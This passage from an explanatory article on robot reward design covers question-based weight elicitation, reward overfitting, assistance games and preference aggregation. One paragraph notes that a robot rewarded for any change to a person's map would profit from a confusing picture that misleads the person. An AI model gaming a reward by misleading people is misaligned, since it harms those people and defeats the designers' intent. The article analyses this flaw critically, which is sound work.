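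The last step finds the weights by asking a person to choose between invented outcomes. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the next question is chosen to split the rest roughly in half. In the earlier example, the choices of a person with firm preferences showed only that a close step costs between 6.7 and 20 times as much as an ordinary step. A good next question is whether a 20-step detour is worth making to avoid two close steps. If so, a close step costs more than 10 ordinary steps, and otherwise it costs less. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

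Each question splits the remaining possibilities, so no answer can contradict an earlier one. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also prevents the method from detecting mistakes. If the person answers one question wrongly, the method permanently rules out the true weights, and every later answer will still look consistent.

The measurements can also be poorly chosen. The paper's example uses peak acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) as a proxy for collisions. A car penalised for these would lose reward for making an emergency stop to prevent a crash. No experiment has tested the framework.

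Its main attraction is that the designer settles the reward before training, so the quirks of a learning program can't influence it. Shi and Knox contrast this with trial and error, citing *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, a 2023 study by Serena Booth and colleagues. The study found that designers can overfit a reward, making it suit the learning program they tuned it with but fail with others. In results from Chen and colleagues, the same hand-written reward produced a success rate of 93.4% with one program and 36.4% with another, so someone who had tried only the first would have had little reason to doubt the reward.

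### Robots that stay uncertain and ask

All of these methods produce a single reward, which the robot then treats as correct. In an assistance game, the robot stays uncertain about the reward. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to learn it from what the person does and says, and it can ask the person questions.

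Suppose a robot has to fetch something from one of two rooms and doesn't know which. The step cost is 0.01, asking a question takes 5 steps, and going to the wrong room wastes 40 steps. Asking therefore lowers the reward by 0.05, and a wrong guess lowers it by 0.40. The robot should ask if its chance of guessing wrong is above 12.5%.

The robots described earlier, which ask about a wooden door or use yes-or-no questions to tell objects apart, apply the same logic to doubt about which object the person means. *Learning Human Perception Dynamics for Informative Robot Communication* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines when a robot should communicate at all. A robot explores a simulated maze while a person with an inaccurate map suggests routes. At each step, the robot can move or send the person a picture. In a study with ten people, it did about as well as robots under closer human control,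 with much less communication and signs of lower mental effort for the people.

That robot receives a separate reward for each change it expects a picture to make to the person's map. The reward counts changes whether or not they are correct, so the robot would also earn it for a confusing picture that led the person to draw walls in the wrong places. In a true assistance game, information has no reward of its own, so a picture or a question is worth sending only if it is likely to lead to a better trip.

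A robot in an assistance game still needs a model of how people's answers relate to what they want. The nurse with the wrong badge would mislead it too, unless it considered that she might be unable to open the door.

### Who supplies the judgement

All of these methods still require a decision about how much a second of someone's time or comfort is worth. With demonstrations and comparisons, that decision depends on who takes part. Suppose 80 nurses and 20 patients each compare a fast, noisy route with a slow, quiet one, and everyone picks the route that suits them. The Bradley–Terry model treats them as one population that prefers the fast route 80% of the time, so it gives that route a return 1.4 higher. The trained robot then takes the fast route every night, against the preference of every patient, only because fewer patients than nurses were asked.

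Designers make this decision when they write the rules for automatic labels, or when they write a language model's prompt and choose the scores that guide the search. Zhao and colleagues gave priority to success and avoiding collisions. The search found rewards that did well on both, but the robots also spent more time in people's way, which the team had not chosen.

Moving the decision can still be worthwhile. A patient can't say what the step cost should be but can say which of two recorded runs is better. A labelling rule is also easier to read and dispute than a table of weights. The designer can test the learned reward by setting aside some of the people's choices and checking whether it predicts them, as Ziebart and colleagues did with 7,403 taxi trips. *SPLC* and *EvoNav* report how often the robot arrived, which doesn't show whether the people around it would have chosen that reward.
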